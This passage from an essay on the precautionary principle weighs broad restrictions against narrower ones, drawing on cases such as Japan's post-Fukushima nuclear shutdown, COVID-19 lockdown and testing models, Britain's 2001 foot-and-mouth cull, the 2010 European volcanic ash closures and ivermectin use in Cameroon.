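Even if the comparison is accurate, it is the wrong one for judging the shutdown, because turning off the other reactors could not save anyone from an accident that had already happened. The deaths the shutdown caused should be compared with the deaths from future accidents it could prevent. Suppose it caused about 1,360 deaths every four years, as many as the evacuation deaths and projected radiation deaths combined. If another accident would kill the same number, the shutdown would have to prevent one every four years to break even. If another accident would kill 100 times as many, preventing a 1% chance of one every four years would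 be enough. Including deaths from fossil fuel pollution would raise both break-even rates.

The evacuation is also harder to judge than its death toll suggests. It was itself a precaution, and it killed over nine times as many people as projections attribute to radiation. But those projections are for a population that was evacuated, so they don't show how many people radiation would have killed if everyone had stayed.

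The government could have reduced the deaths without restarting any reactors, for example by subsidising winter heating. The study therefore shows that a shutdown with higher prices killed people, but it doesn't show that every shutdown would have.

### When to act on the worst case

Some philosophers try to limit precaution by stating when it applies. Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) starts from maximin, a rule that chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Someone who always followed maximin would stay at home in case a car hit them. Gardiner recommends the rule only under four conditions, most of which he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls. Japan's shutdown meets some of these conditions better than others.

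| Condition | Japan's nuclear shutdown |
|---|---|
| Nobody has reliable probabilities | Debatable. Engineers could estimate the risk of an accident, but Fukushima was a reason to doubt their estimates. |
| There is little to gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees | Not met. People relied on affordable electricity to keep warm. |
| The other options could have unacceptable outcomes | Arguably met, if a worse accident could have struck near a large city. |
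| The threat is realistic | Met. An accident had just happened. |

The condition about gains is the best answer to the objection that a large enough loss justifies anything. Gardiner's principle does not support taking away something that people badly need, however bad the worst case is. The condition is a stricter version of the claim that restricting a safe case does comparatively little harm, since that claim lets a larger L make up for a larger c.

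This protection has a drawback. Suppose a technology would greatly improve people's lives but has a substantial, unmeasured chance of killing everyone. Caution may be wise, but Gardiner's principle offers no advice because there is much to gain. The condition about probabilities can also lead us to discard useful information, because a rough range is often enough to choose between policies. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle matches our intuitions about the standard environmental cases, and argues that a handful of practices from navigation match them better.

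In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel requires precautions to be proportional, meaning both consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the principle used to justify it would not also forbid it. It is efficient if no other consistent precaution would achieve the same aim with less harm.

One version of the principle that Steel considers would restrict any activity that has a scientifically plausible way of causing a catastrophe. The consistency requirement then answers Sunstein's objection, because many options have no such route to catastrophe and the principle allows them. Whether Japan's shutdown was consistent depends on what counts as a catastrophe. If 1,360 deaths is enough, the principle forbids the shutdown, because it too could plausibly have caused a catastrophe, by leaving homes unheated. If a catastrophe has to be much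 worse, such as the contamination of Tokyo, the principle allows the shutdown.

The shutdown has more trouble with efficiency. The government could have inspected the reactors and restarted the best protected ones first, or kept them all closed and paid for people's heating. Shutting down every reactor was efficient only while nobody could quickly tell which ones were safe enough, and only if the authorities did what they could to protect people from the cold. Steel's test therefore requires the same evidence as any broad precaution, that safe and dangerous cases cannot be told apart in time, but it also requires the authorities to look for equally cautious options that do less harm or cost less.

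### War as a precaution

In September 2002, a year after the 9/11 attacks, President George W. Bush's administration adopted a strategy of attacking potential enemies before they posed an imminent threat. Stern and Wiener argue in *Precaution Against Terrorism* (2006) that this amounted to applying the precautionary principle to terrorism. The strategy required "rogue" states to show that they had no weapons of mass destruction or terrorist cells, or face possible attack. Like the Wingspread Statement, it placed the burden of proof on the suspected source of danger.

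A government can hardly prove that it has no hidden weapons, because a suspicious observer may treat a search that finds nothing as a bad sign, as DeWitt treated the lack of sabotage in 1942. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because they believed it had hidden weapons, but they found no stockpiles.

Stern and Wiener argue that action against one risk always creates the possibility of others, and that precautions against terrorism tend to be large and expensive, which leaves less for everything else. They think officials should consider worst cases but not act on those alone, and should assess all the risks a measure would reduce together with all those it would increase. American officials already had a process for reviewing, improving or rejecting precautions against health and environmental risks. Stern and Wiener found no similar process for national security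 and urged the government to create one.

Preventive war doesn't guarantee the acceptable minimum that Gardiner's principle requires, because a war can go disastrously wrong. It is also likely to fail Steel's test of consistency. Wars can kill very large numbers of people in well-known ways, so a principle strict enough to justify the war would probably forbid it too. The time a review takes is a weak excuse for skipping it when the threat is not imminent.

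### Uncertainty is not safety

People can also make the opposite mistake of treating ignorance as a reason not to worry. The writer Scott Alexander named this the safe uncertainty fallacy in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen about whether AI might cause human extinction. In its simplest form, the fallacy is to argue that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine.

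In a passage Alexander quotes at length, Cowen argues that nobody foresaw the long-run effects of fire, the printing press or fossil fuels, and he thinks it was good on the whole that people went ahead with fire. He also argues that destruction is easy to describe but it is hard to imagine how a society might adapt, so people who reason at length about the future become more pessimistic and falsely believe they can predict it. He considers extinction from AI a distant possibility, like every other specific future, and would go ahead with AI.

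Alexander tests three readings of this against an imaginary case in which astronomers see a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. On one reading, the starting estimate should be very low because inventions have almost never threatened humanity. But nobody has met a starship before, and the estimate depends on the comparison chosen. Alexander counters that when more intelligent human species have appeared, they have wiped out their predecessors. Even if that history is debatable, it is at least as relevant as the history of the printing press.

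Another reading is that extinction is one of perhaps 100 possible futures and so has a 1% chance. Anyone could lower that figure by inventing more futures, such as ones in which aliens want to sell us things or convert us to their religion. The last reading is that we should assume a danger is absent until someone proves it exists. Alexander compares this with early assurances that there was no evidence of the new coronavirus spreading between people, made before anyone had studied the question.

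Alexander's own rule has a similar weakness. He says someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% chance. But the aliens cannot be 50% likely to be peaceful traders, 50% likely to be missionaries and 50% likely to be hostile. He is more convincing when he says people have to make a best guess and defend it. He put the chance of extinction from AI at 33% and complained that Cowen gave no number.

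Ignorance alone doesn't reduce a risk. Under the expected-loss formulas, if p is equally likely to be zero or 2%, the expected loss from permitting everything is the same as if p were known to be 1%. Cowen's point that destruction is easier to imagine is a good reason to check whether an estimate of p is too high, but not to set it near zero. His history also shows that a ban can prevent benefits no one could have foreseen, as a ban on printing would have done.

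### Dangers that nobody has listed

Unknown dangers don't automatically favour caution if both permitting and restricting may have consequences that nobody has thought of. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) work out what else one has to assume to justify caution.

Standard decision theory starts from a list of situations that might be true and treats anything off the list as impossible. Dominitz and Manski add a "residual state", which covers everything not on the list. Each situation, including the residual state, gets a degree of membership between zero and one that determines how much it counts. Unlike probabilities, these weights need not add up to one. Someone choosing a climate policy, for example, could give weight to each existing climate model and to the possibility that all of them are wrong.

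Nobody knows how well each policy would do in the residual state, so Dominitz and Manski propose setting limits on the difference between them. Suppose permitting a technology looks better than restricting it by a weighted total of 2 across the listed situations. Suppose also that the residual state has a weight of 0.1, and that restriction would do better there by between 5 and 100. After weighting, that advantage is between 0.5 and 10. This range includes values both below and above 2, so the weighted total does not settle the choice. Restriction would clearly win if its advantage in the residual state were known to be more than 20.

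Another method, minimax regret, is to choose the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best available result. If restriction's largest weighted shortfall in any listed situation is 4, this method favors restriction, because permitting the technology could fall short by 10. Only the upper limit on the danger matters in that comparison. If the danger has no upper limit, minimax regret favors restriction however little weight the residual state has, and the original objection applies again. If unforeseen results of the restriction could also be bad without limit, the method gives no basis for choosing between the policies.

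Anyone who favours precaution therefore has to assume that permitting the activity would bring worse surprises than restricting it. Dominitz and Manski take this idea from Grant and Quiggin (2013), who describe a choice between an option with well-understood consequences and one that depends heavily on unknowns. If most surprises are unpleasant, a study of the known risks will make the second option look better than it is.

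The assumption is fairly plausible when a restriction keeps something new out of use, such as an untested organism, because people already know what life is like without it. It is less plausible when a restriction removes something people rely on, as in Japan, where the shutdown itself caused deaths. Sunstein's warning applies even to new things, because familiar conditions can seem safer than they are. Dominitz and Manski admit that decision-makers may find it hard to choose a weight for the residual state, and plan to study whether people can use such weights in practice.

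## What did broad measures cost and prevent in epidemics?

In an epidemic, officials often can't tell who is infected, and the disease spreads while they try to find out. Many governments responded to COVID-19 in 2020 by restricting almost everyone. In 2001 Britain responded to foot-and-mouth disease, a viral infection of farm animals, by killing livestock on farms next to infected ones. Epidemiologists can use equations for how diseases spread to estimate how much harm would have been avoided by better separating the infected from the uninfected. Most of these estimates come from simulations, and some assume conditions that no government could have met.

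### Why waiting is expensive

Berger, Herkenhoff and Mongey (2020), in *An SEIR Infectious Disease Model with Testing and Conditional Quarantine*, cite early press reports that 50–75% of infected people in one Italian town had no symptoms, as did about half of those who tested positive in Iceland. At those rates, an airport officer checking for fever would miss at least half of the carriers. In the 1,000-case example, sorting does better than restricting everyone only if the test misses fewer than 1% of dangerous cases.

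Infections also multiply while officials wait for symptoms or test results. Reported US cases grew by about 31% a day between 1 and 19 March 2020, according to Berger and his co-authors, who left out days when the count rose by 50% or more. At that rate, cases double about every 2.6 days. The table shows how many infections 1,000 would become after various delays, both at that rate and if they doubled once a week.

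| Delay | Growth of 31% a day | Doubling once a week |
|---|---|---|
| 4 days (a slow laboratory test) | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| 6 days (typical time before COVID-19 symptoms) | 5,100 | 1,800 |
| 14 days | 44,000 | 4,000 |

Part of the 31% growth probably reflected wider testing, so infections may have grown more slowly than reported cases. But even if infections doubled only once a week, they would quadruple during a two-week wait.

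For the same reason, one missed carrier can do a lot of damage early in an epidemic. If each carrier infects 2.5 others, one carrier leads to about 98 new infections in the fifth round alone. Once the virus is widespread, other carriers would have infected many of the same people anyway, so missing one more carrier matters much less.

### A call to restrict movement early

Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb (2020), in *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens*, urged governments to restrict movement while little was known about the new coronavirus. They published their note on 26 January, three days after China restricted travel from Wuhan, where the outbreak began.

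They expected early estimates of the danger to be too low. Earlier epidemics had spread through a less connected world. A few superspreaders cause many of the infections, and averages from small samples often leave them out. Deaths lag behind diagnoses, so early death counts are incomplete. Temperature checks at ports might fail if some carriers had no symptoms, and a large outbreak would overwhelm any attempt to isolate patients and trace their contacts. They argued that reducing travel was the only approach that would work even if these estimates were wrong. They also applied Taleb's argument about repeated risks of ruin to pandemics.

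The note's warning about temperature checks was good, given how many carriers turned out to have no symptoms. But it goes too far in claiming that practically all the uncertainty makes the problem worse. Early figures can also make a disease look deadlier than it is, because mild infections go uncounted. The note says only that reducing movement "will cost something" in the short term, not how long the restrictions should last or what finding should end them. It also ignores that new pathogens appear fairly often and most never cause a pandemic, so a government that closed its borders for each one would mostly be responding to false alarms.

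The medical researcher John Ioannidis complained that governments were making decisions without reliable data. *ERRORS 101*, a web post introducing a discussion with Taleb and Bar-Yam, summarises their view that governments should act without such data when a whole system is at risk, and that acting earlier would have cost much less. They are right that waiting for data is also a decision, and a harmful one when cases double every few days. But Ioannidis's complaint becomes stronger the longer a restriction lasts, because a government that still lacks basic data after several months has usually failed to collect it.

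Other critics worried about how people would react to a cordon. Evidence Aid's *How worried should we be about the Novel Coronavirus?* objected that sealing off an area penalises uninfected residents, encourages people to escape by back roads and gives infected people a reason to hide their symptoms. These reactions would make a cordon more harmful and less effective. The article still called quarantines essential and recommended adjusting them as doctors learned who was most at risk.

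### Stricter lockdowns for older people

COVID-19 is far more dangerous to the old than to the young. *Optimal Targeted Lockdowns in a Multigroup SIR Model* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2021) uses this difference to estimate what governments lose by imposing the same lockdown on everyone. It divides American adults into three age groups and models how people in each group go from susceptible to infected, and then recover or die.

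| Group | Share of adults | Deaths per 1,000 infections | Average earnings (under-65s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–49 | 53% | 1 | 1 |
| 50–64 | 26% | 10 | 1 |
| 65 and over | 21% | 60 | 0.26 |

The number of infected people in group j changes according to

dIⱼ/dt = β(1 − θLⱼ)Sⱼ × Σₖ η(1 − θLₖ)Iₖ − γIⱼ

S and I are the numbers of susceptible and infected people. L is the strictness of a group's lockdown, from 0 to 1, and θ is the share of contacts that a full lockdown prevents (set at 75% in the study). β measures how easily the virus spreads, η is the share of carriers whom the authorities fail to isolate (90%), and γ is the rate at which infections end. The sum over k adds up infections from all three groups, which mix equally.

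Lockdown appears twice in the equation because it both protects susceptible people and limits how much infected people spread the virus. Putting an older person in full lockdown reduces their risk from an unrestricted younger carrier by 75%. If younger people are also in the strictest lockdown the model allows them, which leaves 30% at essential work, the reduction is 88%, so even the targeted policies restrict younger people.

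Acemoglu and his colleagues modeled an epidemic in which a vaccine ends it after a year and a half and people locked down at home produce 60% less. They looked for the lockdowns with the lowest economic loss for a given number of deaths, and compared a uniform policy with one that treats people over 65 differently.

| Aim | Policy | Deaths per 1,000 adults | Loss, as % of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
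| Keep deaths low | Uniform | 1.0 | 25.9 |
| Keep deaths low | Separate rule for over-65s | 1.0 | 17.6 |
| Limit economic losses | Uniform | 7.2 | 10 |
| Limit economic losses | Separate rule for over-65s | 2.7 | 10 |

Applying the same rules to all ages costs about 8% of a year's GDP if the government keeps deaths low, or leads to 4.5 more deaths per 1,000 adults if it limits the economic loss instead. Adding a third rule for the middle-aged hardly improves either result.

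When the aim is to keep deaths low, the separate rule reduces deaths among the old from 3.8 to 2.7 per 1,000 but raises them among the middle-aged from 0.6 to 1.4. It also keeps the old in lockdown until the vaccine arrives. The young and middle-aged still spend a long time under milder restrictions, so the policy is still a broad precaution, with an extra restriction on the old.

Age is also a proxy for the risk of dying of the virus, not of spreading it, so finding carriers is a separate task. Officials can apply age-based rules without a medical test, and the people under the strictest rules are the ones the rules protect most. In the study, adding better testing and measures to keep the age groups apart reduces the loss to 4.8% of GDP, with the same low number of deaths.

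Targeting helps mostly because the death rate in the oldest group is sixty times that in the youngest. Older people's low earnings matter little, since the best policy treats older people who work for full wages almost the same as those who are retired. The gains also remain if lockdown causes everyone hardship beyond lost output, or if contacts between age groups follow British survey data instead of being equal.

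Other assumptions are more worrying. The model leaves out everyone under 20, so it also omits the harm from closing schools. It assumes that the government chooses how much each group reduces its contacts, but people may stay at home without an order or ignore one. In *Optimal Targeted Lockdowns in a Multi-Group SIR Model*, a set of slides on the same work, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and colleagues warn that it is "not a literal policy prescription".

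The predicted death rates are much less reliable than the comparison between policies. Marginal Revolution's blog post *A multi-risk SIR model with optimally targeted lockdown* (2020) quotes the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, in which 1.83% of people died under the best uniform policy and the economic loss was 24.3% of GDP. In the published version, only 0.1% of adults die under a uniform policy with a slightly larger loss. The two versions make different assumptions, including about how fast the virus spreads. Targeted policies did far better in both, and in the earlier version they reduced the death rate to 0.71% with the same economic loss.

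The best lockdown also depends heavily on how much the government values a life. If it values an average young person's life at $2.8 million, the best uniform lockdown is fairly short and allows most of the deaths in the table. At $3.8 million, the best uniform lockdown lasts almost until the vaccine arrives.

### Testing in place of general quarantine

Berger, Herkenhoff and Mongey's model groups people by infection instead of age. It has five health states: never infected, infected without symptoms, infected with symptoms, recovered and dead. Everyone alive is also either in quarantine or out of it. Officials can't tell people who were never infected from carriers without symptoms unless they test them, so they have to treat untested people in both groups alike.

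Each carrier initially infects 2.5 others, symptoms appear after six days on average, and 1% of infected people die. Quarantine halves a person's contacts and output. People with symptoms go straight into quarantine under both of the policies the study compares:

- **Common quarantine.** There is no testing of people without symptoms. Each day 1% of those still free enter quarantine, about the rate at which Americans came under stay-at-home orders in March 2020.
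- **Testing with targeted quarantine.** Officials test 0.5% of people without symptoms each day, chosen at random. Those who test positive enter quarantine, and those who test negative enter it at only a fifth of the usual rate.

Berger and his co-authors chose that last rate so that both policies would lead to nearly the same number of deaths.

| Policy | US deaths after 200 days | US deaths after 600 days | Output after 200 days | Output after 300 days |
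|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2,572,000 | 3,040,000 | 91% | 99% |
| Common quarantine | 24,000 | 880,000 | 58% | 55% |
| Testing with targeted quarantine | 12,300 | 868,000 | 65% | 62% |

Over the first year, output measured relative to its level before the pandemic is 10% higher with testing than without. The peak number of people with symptoms is also slightly lower and arrives about two months later, which gives hospitals more time to prepare. But output still falls by more than a third, because officials keep quarantining people they haven't tested.

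Testing makes a larger difference if quarantine prevents 70% of contacts instead of half. Officials can then exempt everyone who tests negative and quarantine untested people at less than a third of the original rate, without increasing deaths.

The model understates how hard testing is. The modeled testing would have required 1.7 million tests a day, when the United States was doing about 50,000, mostly on people who already had symptoms. In the model, tests are always accurate, and negative results never go out of date because officials learn immediately if someone who tested negative later becomes infected.

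That last assumption probably accounts for much of the benefit. At a testing rate of 0.5% a day, a person waits 200 days for a test on average, while symptoms appear after six days, so random testing would find only about 3% of carriers before they developed symptoms. But after 200 days, officials would have tested over 60% of the people still without symptoms, and they would know at once if anyone who had tested negative later caught the virus, which no real test can tell them. Berger and his co-authors say that the model is not ready for "serious quantitative work".

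A later version, *Testing and reopening in an SEIR model* (Berger, Herkenhoff and colleagues, 2022), has a more practical testing policy. In its model, some carriers never develop symptoms and people respond to changes in the risk. Testing every two weeks more than halves the loss of output and keeps deaths below the forecast for existing policies. With a fixed budget, cheap tests that miss more infections do better than perfect tests because officials can use them more often.

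This result shows that a test below the break-even sensitivity can still be useful if people take it repeatedly. A test that misses 30% of carriers misses only 9% after two attempts if its errors are independent. They may not be, since the test might miss someone who carries very little virus both times. A carrier found on the second attempt may also have already infected someone.

*Optimal Covid-19 Quarantine and Testing Policies* concludes that massive testing would make lockdowns almost unnecessary. The economist Andreas Hornstein reaches a more moderate conclusion by simulating the United States without the sharp fall in employment of spring 2020. Deaths rise in his simulation, but a modest, permanent improvement in quarantine offsets the increase. Contact tracing and random testing save more lives, with diminishing returns.

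### What happened in real lockdowns

These simulations estimate what better sorting would save, not how many deaths real lockdowns prevented. In the 2020 model by Berger and his co-authors, common quarantine prevents about 2.2 million American deaths compared with a scenario in which people keep meeting as usual while millions die. In reality, many people would have stayed at home without being told to, so an actual order would have prevented fewer deaths.

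Records of how fast the virus spread are better evidence, though they disagree. Berger and his co-authors cite two estimates for the early outbreak in China. Kucharski and colleagues found that the average number of people each carrier infected fell from 2.35 one week before the travel restrictions of 23 January to 1.05 one week after. Wang and colleagues, using data from Wuhan, estimated that it fell from 3.86 to 0.32 after the full lockdown. At 1.05 the epidemic still grows slowly, while at 0.32 it shrinks by two-thirds with each round of infection. The estimates probably differ partly because one week was too short for the later measures to have their full effect. Kucharski's estimate, a fall of about half, is also closer to the American model's assumption that quarantine halves a person's contacts.

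In April 2020, the average carrier in Germany was infecting fewer than one other person. The government began easing restrictions on 20 April, and that number rose again in early May. The timing suggests that the restrictions had reduced the spread. But Germans had also become more careful on their own, so the restrictions can't account for the whole reduction.

Voluntary caution also complicates estimates of economic harm. A restaurant whose customers fear infection will lose money whether or not the government closes it. An estimate that subtracts the effects of this caution from the deaths a lockdown prevented, but not from the economic losses attributed to it, makes the lockdown look worse than it was. The opposite mistake makes it look better. Estimates can therefore conflict even when they use the same records of deaths and output.

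Finding and quarantining infected people might have replaced the stay-at-home order in Texas, but only if the state had built up its capacity to find them before it reopened in spring 2020. *Assessing effects of reopening policies on COVID-19 pandemic in Texas* describes a model fitted to data from before the reopening. In the model, keeping the order would have controlled the epidemic by the end of the year. Reopening could have worked about as well if people had kept their contacts low and the state had at least doubled the rates at which it detected and quarantined infected people. The actual epidemic was much worse than in either scenario.

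### The foot-and-mouth cull of 2001

Foot-and-mouth disease infects cattle, sheep and pigs, and countries that have it lose much of their trade in animals and meat. The British epidemic of 2001 began on a pig farm. Thrusfield's *Veterinary epidemiology in disease-control policy-making* reports that the virus had spread widely through sheep markets before anyone identified the first case. Kahn's *Modeling disease spread* (2009) calls the government's first attempts to find, kill and bury infected animals within a day "sluggish at best".

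The traditional approach was to kill the animals on infected farms and on farms that vets had linked to them, for example through shared vehicles. In late March the government added two broader culls. One covered about 700,000 sheep on 2,000 farms within three kilometres of infected farms in north Cumbria and south-west Scotland. The other, the contiguous cull, covered every farm that bordered an infected one. Officials were to kill the animals on an infected farm within 24 hours and those on neighbouring farms within 48.

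Vets could not see foot-and-mouth disease in animals early in an infection, and a laboratory might need two to four days to grow the virus from a sample. Waiting for symptoms or results could therefore give the virus time to reach more farms. *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease* (Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues, 2009) gives a second reason for culling neighbouring herds, which is that removing uninfected animals leaves the virus fewer places to spread to, much as a firebreak does. Killing healthy herds therefore had some benefit, and even a perfect test might not have removed every reason to do it.

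By one count, the disease struck 2,026 farms, and officials culled animals on about 8,570 others as a precaution. That is more than four additional farms for each one known to be infected, though some of them probably had undetected infections. About half of the cattle and 72% of the sheep killed to control the disease came from farms without a declared outbreak.

*Lessons to be learned from foot-and-mouth outbreaks* (Donaldson, 2016) gives a total of about 6.5 million animals killed and a cost of £10 billion. *Use and abuse of mathematical models* (Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor, 2006) puts the total at about ten million animals. Some counts may have left out lambs and calves killed with their mothers.

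Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor argue that "unvalidated predictive models" drove the culling policy. Donaldson, who ran the country's main foot-and-mouth laboratory and sat on the government's science group, thought the most influential model, from Imperial College London, had two errors. It did not account for which species a farm kept, although species differ greatly in how much virus they give off and how easily they catch it. In the model, a whole herd also became infected at once and gave off as much virus as possible until slaughter. Both would tend to exaggerate the danger to neighbouring farms.

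The other main criticism is that the emergency had already begun to ease when the contiguous cull started. Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues (2011), in *Destructive tension*, conclude that the traditional cull and a national ban on moving livestock had controlled the spread seven days earlier. Donaldson puts the national peak at 21 March or earlier, and the start of the contiguous cull at 29 March (Tildesley and colleagues say 27 March). Farmers Weekly's *Contiguous cull needless* reported that beef farmers made the same complaint during the epidemic.

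Tildesley and colleagues defend the policy with a different model that accounts for each farm's location and its numbers of cattle and sheep. They used records from 2001 to estimate how readily the virus spread, then simulated the epidemic with and without the contiguous cull. In the simulations, fewer farms lost their animals, whether to infection or to the cull itself, when officials culled neighbouring farms, and the best national policy was to cull all of them. In practice, officials had tended to choose the neighbours least likely to be infected, often small sheep farms, but even that did more good than harm in the simulations. The University of Warwick, where one of the modellers worked, also says the outbreak would have been much larger and longer if officials had culled only infected farms.

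The early peak shows that the contiguous cull did not turn the epidemic around, but new cases continued until 30 September, and killing neighbours' animals may have prevented more. A simulation can't settle how the epidemic would have declined without the cull, because the result depends on how far the virus would have spread between neighbouring farms, which the critics dispute. Neither side is independent. Donaldson had opposed the cull at the time, Thrusfield co-wrote both of the critical papers, and Tildesley and colleagues adapted a model that had been built during the epidemic to advise on it.

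The evidence against the three-kilometre sheep cull is stronger. Mansley and colleagues report that blood tests on the culled sheep found infection in only one flock. If hidden infections in sheep had been driving the epidemic, the tests should have found many more infected flocks.

Even the critics say the ban on moving livestock helped end the epidemic. The ban was a broad precaution because it applied to healthy animals as well as infected ones. It was much less drastic than killing the neighbours' herds, but it still harmed healthy animals. Farmers could not move them to food or shelter, and the government killed about 2.3 million for welfare reasons. Vaccination might have spared other healthy animals. The science group unanimously supported vaccinating 200,000 cattle in Cumbria and letting them live, but according to Donaldson, farmers' leaders and the food industry resisted.

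Faster tests also existed in 2001. Donaldson's laboratory used one to screen many samples, but its contract required it to confirm results with slower methods that international rules prescribed. In both epidemics, some of the losses from treating safe and dangerous cases alike resulted from decisions made before the emergency about which tests to approve and how many to be ready to carry out. Those decisions were harder to make once the United States needed 1.7 million tests a day, or British vets needed answers within 48 hours.

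## When should a broad restriction give way to a narrower one, and why is it often late?

Authorities adopt a broad precaution based on what they know and can do at the time, and both can change. A restriction that was justified when a test took four days may not be once the test takes four minutes. An exit condition is a finding, event or date, stated in advance, that will lead the authorities to narrow or lift a restriction. Without one, the people who administer the restriction can keep raising the standard for ending it. For example, an AI developer that pauses training needs to say what finding would allow it to resume.

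### Five grounds for narrowing

| What has changed | What the authorities should check |
|---|---|
| A test can now sort the cases | Whether its sensitivity exceeds the break-even level in trials on cases like the real ones |
| Someone can pick out a safer subgroup | Whether danger is so rare in the subgroup that permitting all of it does less harm than restricting it |
| Doctors or engineers can now treat or repair the harm | Whether the loss that remains after treatment still justifies restricting every case |
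| Restricting safe cases has become more costly | Whether that loss now exceeds the harm from the misses that sorting would allow |
| The time set aside for learning has run out | Whether anyone learned what they set out to learn and, if not, whether the restriction is worth keeping permanently |

In the 1,000-case example, the authorities can release a subgroup if fewer than about one in 10,000 of its members are dangerous. They can rarely establish this by counting incidents, but they often can by understanding how the danger works. For example, the Army could have known without statistics that the babies it removed from the West Coast were not saboteurs, because babies are incapable of sabotage.

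Treatment has to be very effective to justify sorting cases instead of restricting them all. In the same example, it would have to prevent about 82% of the damage from a missed dangerous case before sorting became the better choice. It also has to reach the people harmed in time to help them.

Several changes can together justify narrowing a restriction even when none of them would alone. Suppose treatment halves the damage from a miss and the loss from restricting a safe case triples. After either change alone, restricting everyone is still the best policy. After both, sorting results in a loss of 2,797, compared with 2,970 for restricting everyone. An authority that considers separately whether each change is enough will keep the restriction too long.

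The ground about learning follows from option value. In the earlier example of a technology with a 10% chance of being dangerous, permitting it was better than banning it permanently, so permitting it is also the better choice if the waiting period ends and nobody has learned anything. If the chance of danger were 20%, a permanent ban would be better. The authorities can reasonably decide to permit the technology or to ban it permanently, but they can't reasonably keep calling the restriction temporary. If they ask for more time because nobody paid for the research, they should say who will pay for it now.

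Authorities also need to be able to tighten a rule again if narrowing it was a mistake. Otherwise, they have good reason to refuse to relax it at all until they are certain.

### Provisional measures in law

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) accepts that governments may act before the science is settled, but says their measures should be proportionate to the level of protection they have chosen, consistent with what they already do about similar risks, and open to review as new data arrive. Governments should also compare the benefits and costs of acting with those of not acting. A total ban is sometimes the only possible response, but they should consider less restrictive measures that would protect people equally well, such as provisional limits or tighter controls.

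The Commission's communication ties the length of a measure to scientific progress rather than to a fixed period. Officials should keep the measure while the data are "incomplete, imprecise or inconclusive" and the risk still seems too high. This is a weak exit condition, because data on a rare danger are nearly always incomplete. The Commission partly compensates by requiring research to continue and by saying that tight budgets and political priorities should not excuse long delays in getting results. Where a product needs approval before sale, the company must do the research, which it has an incentive to finish but also to steer toward a particular answer. The communication is only guidance and does not change EU law.

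World trade law has a binding version. The SPS Agreement covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from pests, diseases and unsafe food, and it normally requires governments to have sufficient scientific evidence for them. Article 5.7 allows a government to act provisionally without that evidence. In a 1999 ruling, the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, divided the article into four conditions:

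1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The government bases its measure on the relevant information that is available.
3. It seeks the further information needed for a more objective assessment of the risk.
4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

A government that fails any one of them loses the protection of the article.

Japan let in fruit and nuts that might carry the codling moth, a pest not found there, only after the exporter had shown that fumigation and cold storage killed the moth. It required a new trial for every variety. According to the summary in the WTO's *Japan – Measures Affecting Agricultural Products*, the United States complained in 1997 that Japan did this even when the treatment had already worked on other varieties of the same product. Japan treated every new variety of apple, for example, as dangerous because varieties might differ.

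Japan's defence under Article 5.7 failed because it had not tried to find out whether differences between varieties changed how well the treatment worked. The Appellate Body found that the information Japan had collected did not address this question. The missing information would have been fairly easy to get, and Japan had not reviewed its requirement in a reasonable time, although the duty to do so had existed only since January 1995. The United States had not proved that the differences were irrelevant, and nobody had shown that the fruit was safe. One of the scientists advising the panel thought that neither side's position had a scientific basis and regretted that nobody had set up a research programme.

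Article 5.7 requires a government to seek information but not to find any, as the Appellate Body noted, so research that never reaches a conclusion might satisfy it indefinitely. The duty can be enforced only if another government brings a case. Governments do that for their exporters, but a person under a domestic restriction has no government to bring a case for them.

### Volcanic ash over Europe

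Volcanic ash can melt inside a jet engine and stop it. In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines in ash over Indonesia, as did a KLM 747 over Alaska in 1989. Both crews restarted their engines and landed safely. International guidance afterwards was for pilots to avoid ash at any concentration, because manufacturers had not agreed on a safe level.

This caused little disruption when eruptions affected only a few routes that pilots could change. In April 2010 the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull sent ash over some of the busiest airspace in the world. Authorities closed most of northern Europe's airspace from 15 April. In about a week, airlines cancelled some 100,000 flights and around ten million passengers had to change their plans. The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, estimated that they lost $1.7 billion in revenue.

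Airlines ran test flights without passengers and reported no damage. On 20 April, after talks with manufacturers, Britain's Civil Aviation Authority allowed flights where forecasters expected less than 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre of air. It required extra inspections for flights in the more contaminated part of that range. In May it allowed flights for a limited time at up to 4 milligrams, if the manufacturers of the aircraft and engines agreed.

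The cost of avoiding the ash had risen in those five days, though the danger had not changed. The higher cost made manufacturers willing to name a tolerable concentration, which they had not done in the decades since the first engine failures. But the limit was not well validated. There were few test flights, and even if 30 aircraft return undamaged, the true rate of damage could still be nearly 10%. Forecasts of ash concentration were also rough, so a pilot could meet much more ash than predicted.

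The new limits had their first serious test in May 2011, when Grímsvötn, another Icelandic volcano, erupted. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, counted about 900 cancellations out of some 90,000 planned flights over three days. The new limits weren't the only reason for the smaller disruption, because the ash also cleared much sooner than in the earlier eruption. But no airliner lost its engines, and far more flew than a rule of avoiding all ash would have allowed.

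### Ivermectin and the African eye worm

Ivermectin is a cheap drug against river blindness, a disease caused by a parasitic worm. Health workers usually give it to whole communities without testing anyone. In parts of Central Africa, many people also carry *Loa loa*, the African eye worm, whose larvae live in the blood. The drug kills these larvae too, and in people with very large numbers of them it can cause brain damage and death. In *“Test and not treat” for onchocerciasis control*, Kamgno, Pion and colleagues (2017) report more than 500 such reactions since 1990, about 60 of them fatal.

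In 1999 health workers gave ivermectin to about 6,000 people in the Okola district of Cameroon. Twenty-three had severe neurological reactions and three died. The health ministry stopped the campaign. It later resumed treatment in the five of the district's 11 areas where river blindness was most common, and kept the restriction in the other six. There was still no better test for who could safely take the drug. The ministry resumed treatment because the benefits in those five areas outweighed the risk, in line with the World Health Organization's view.

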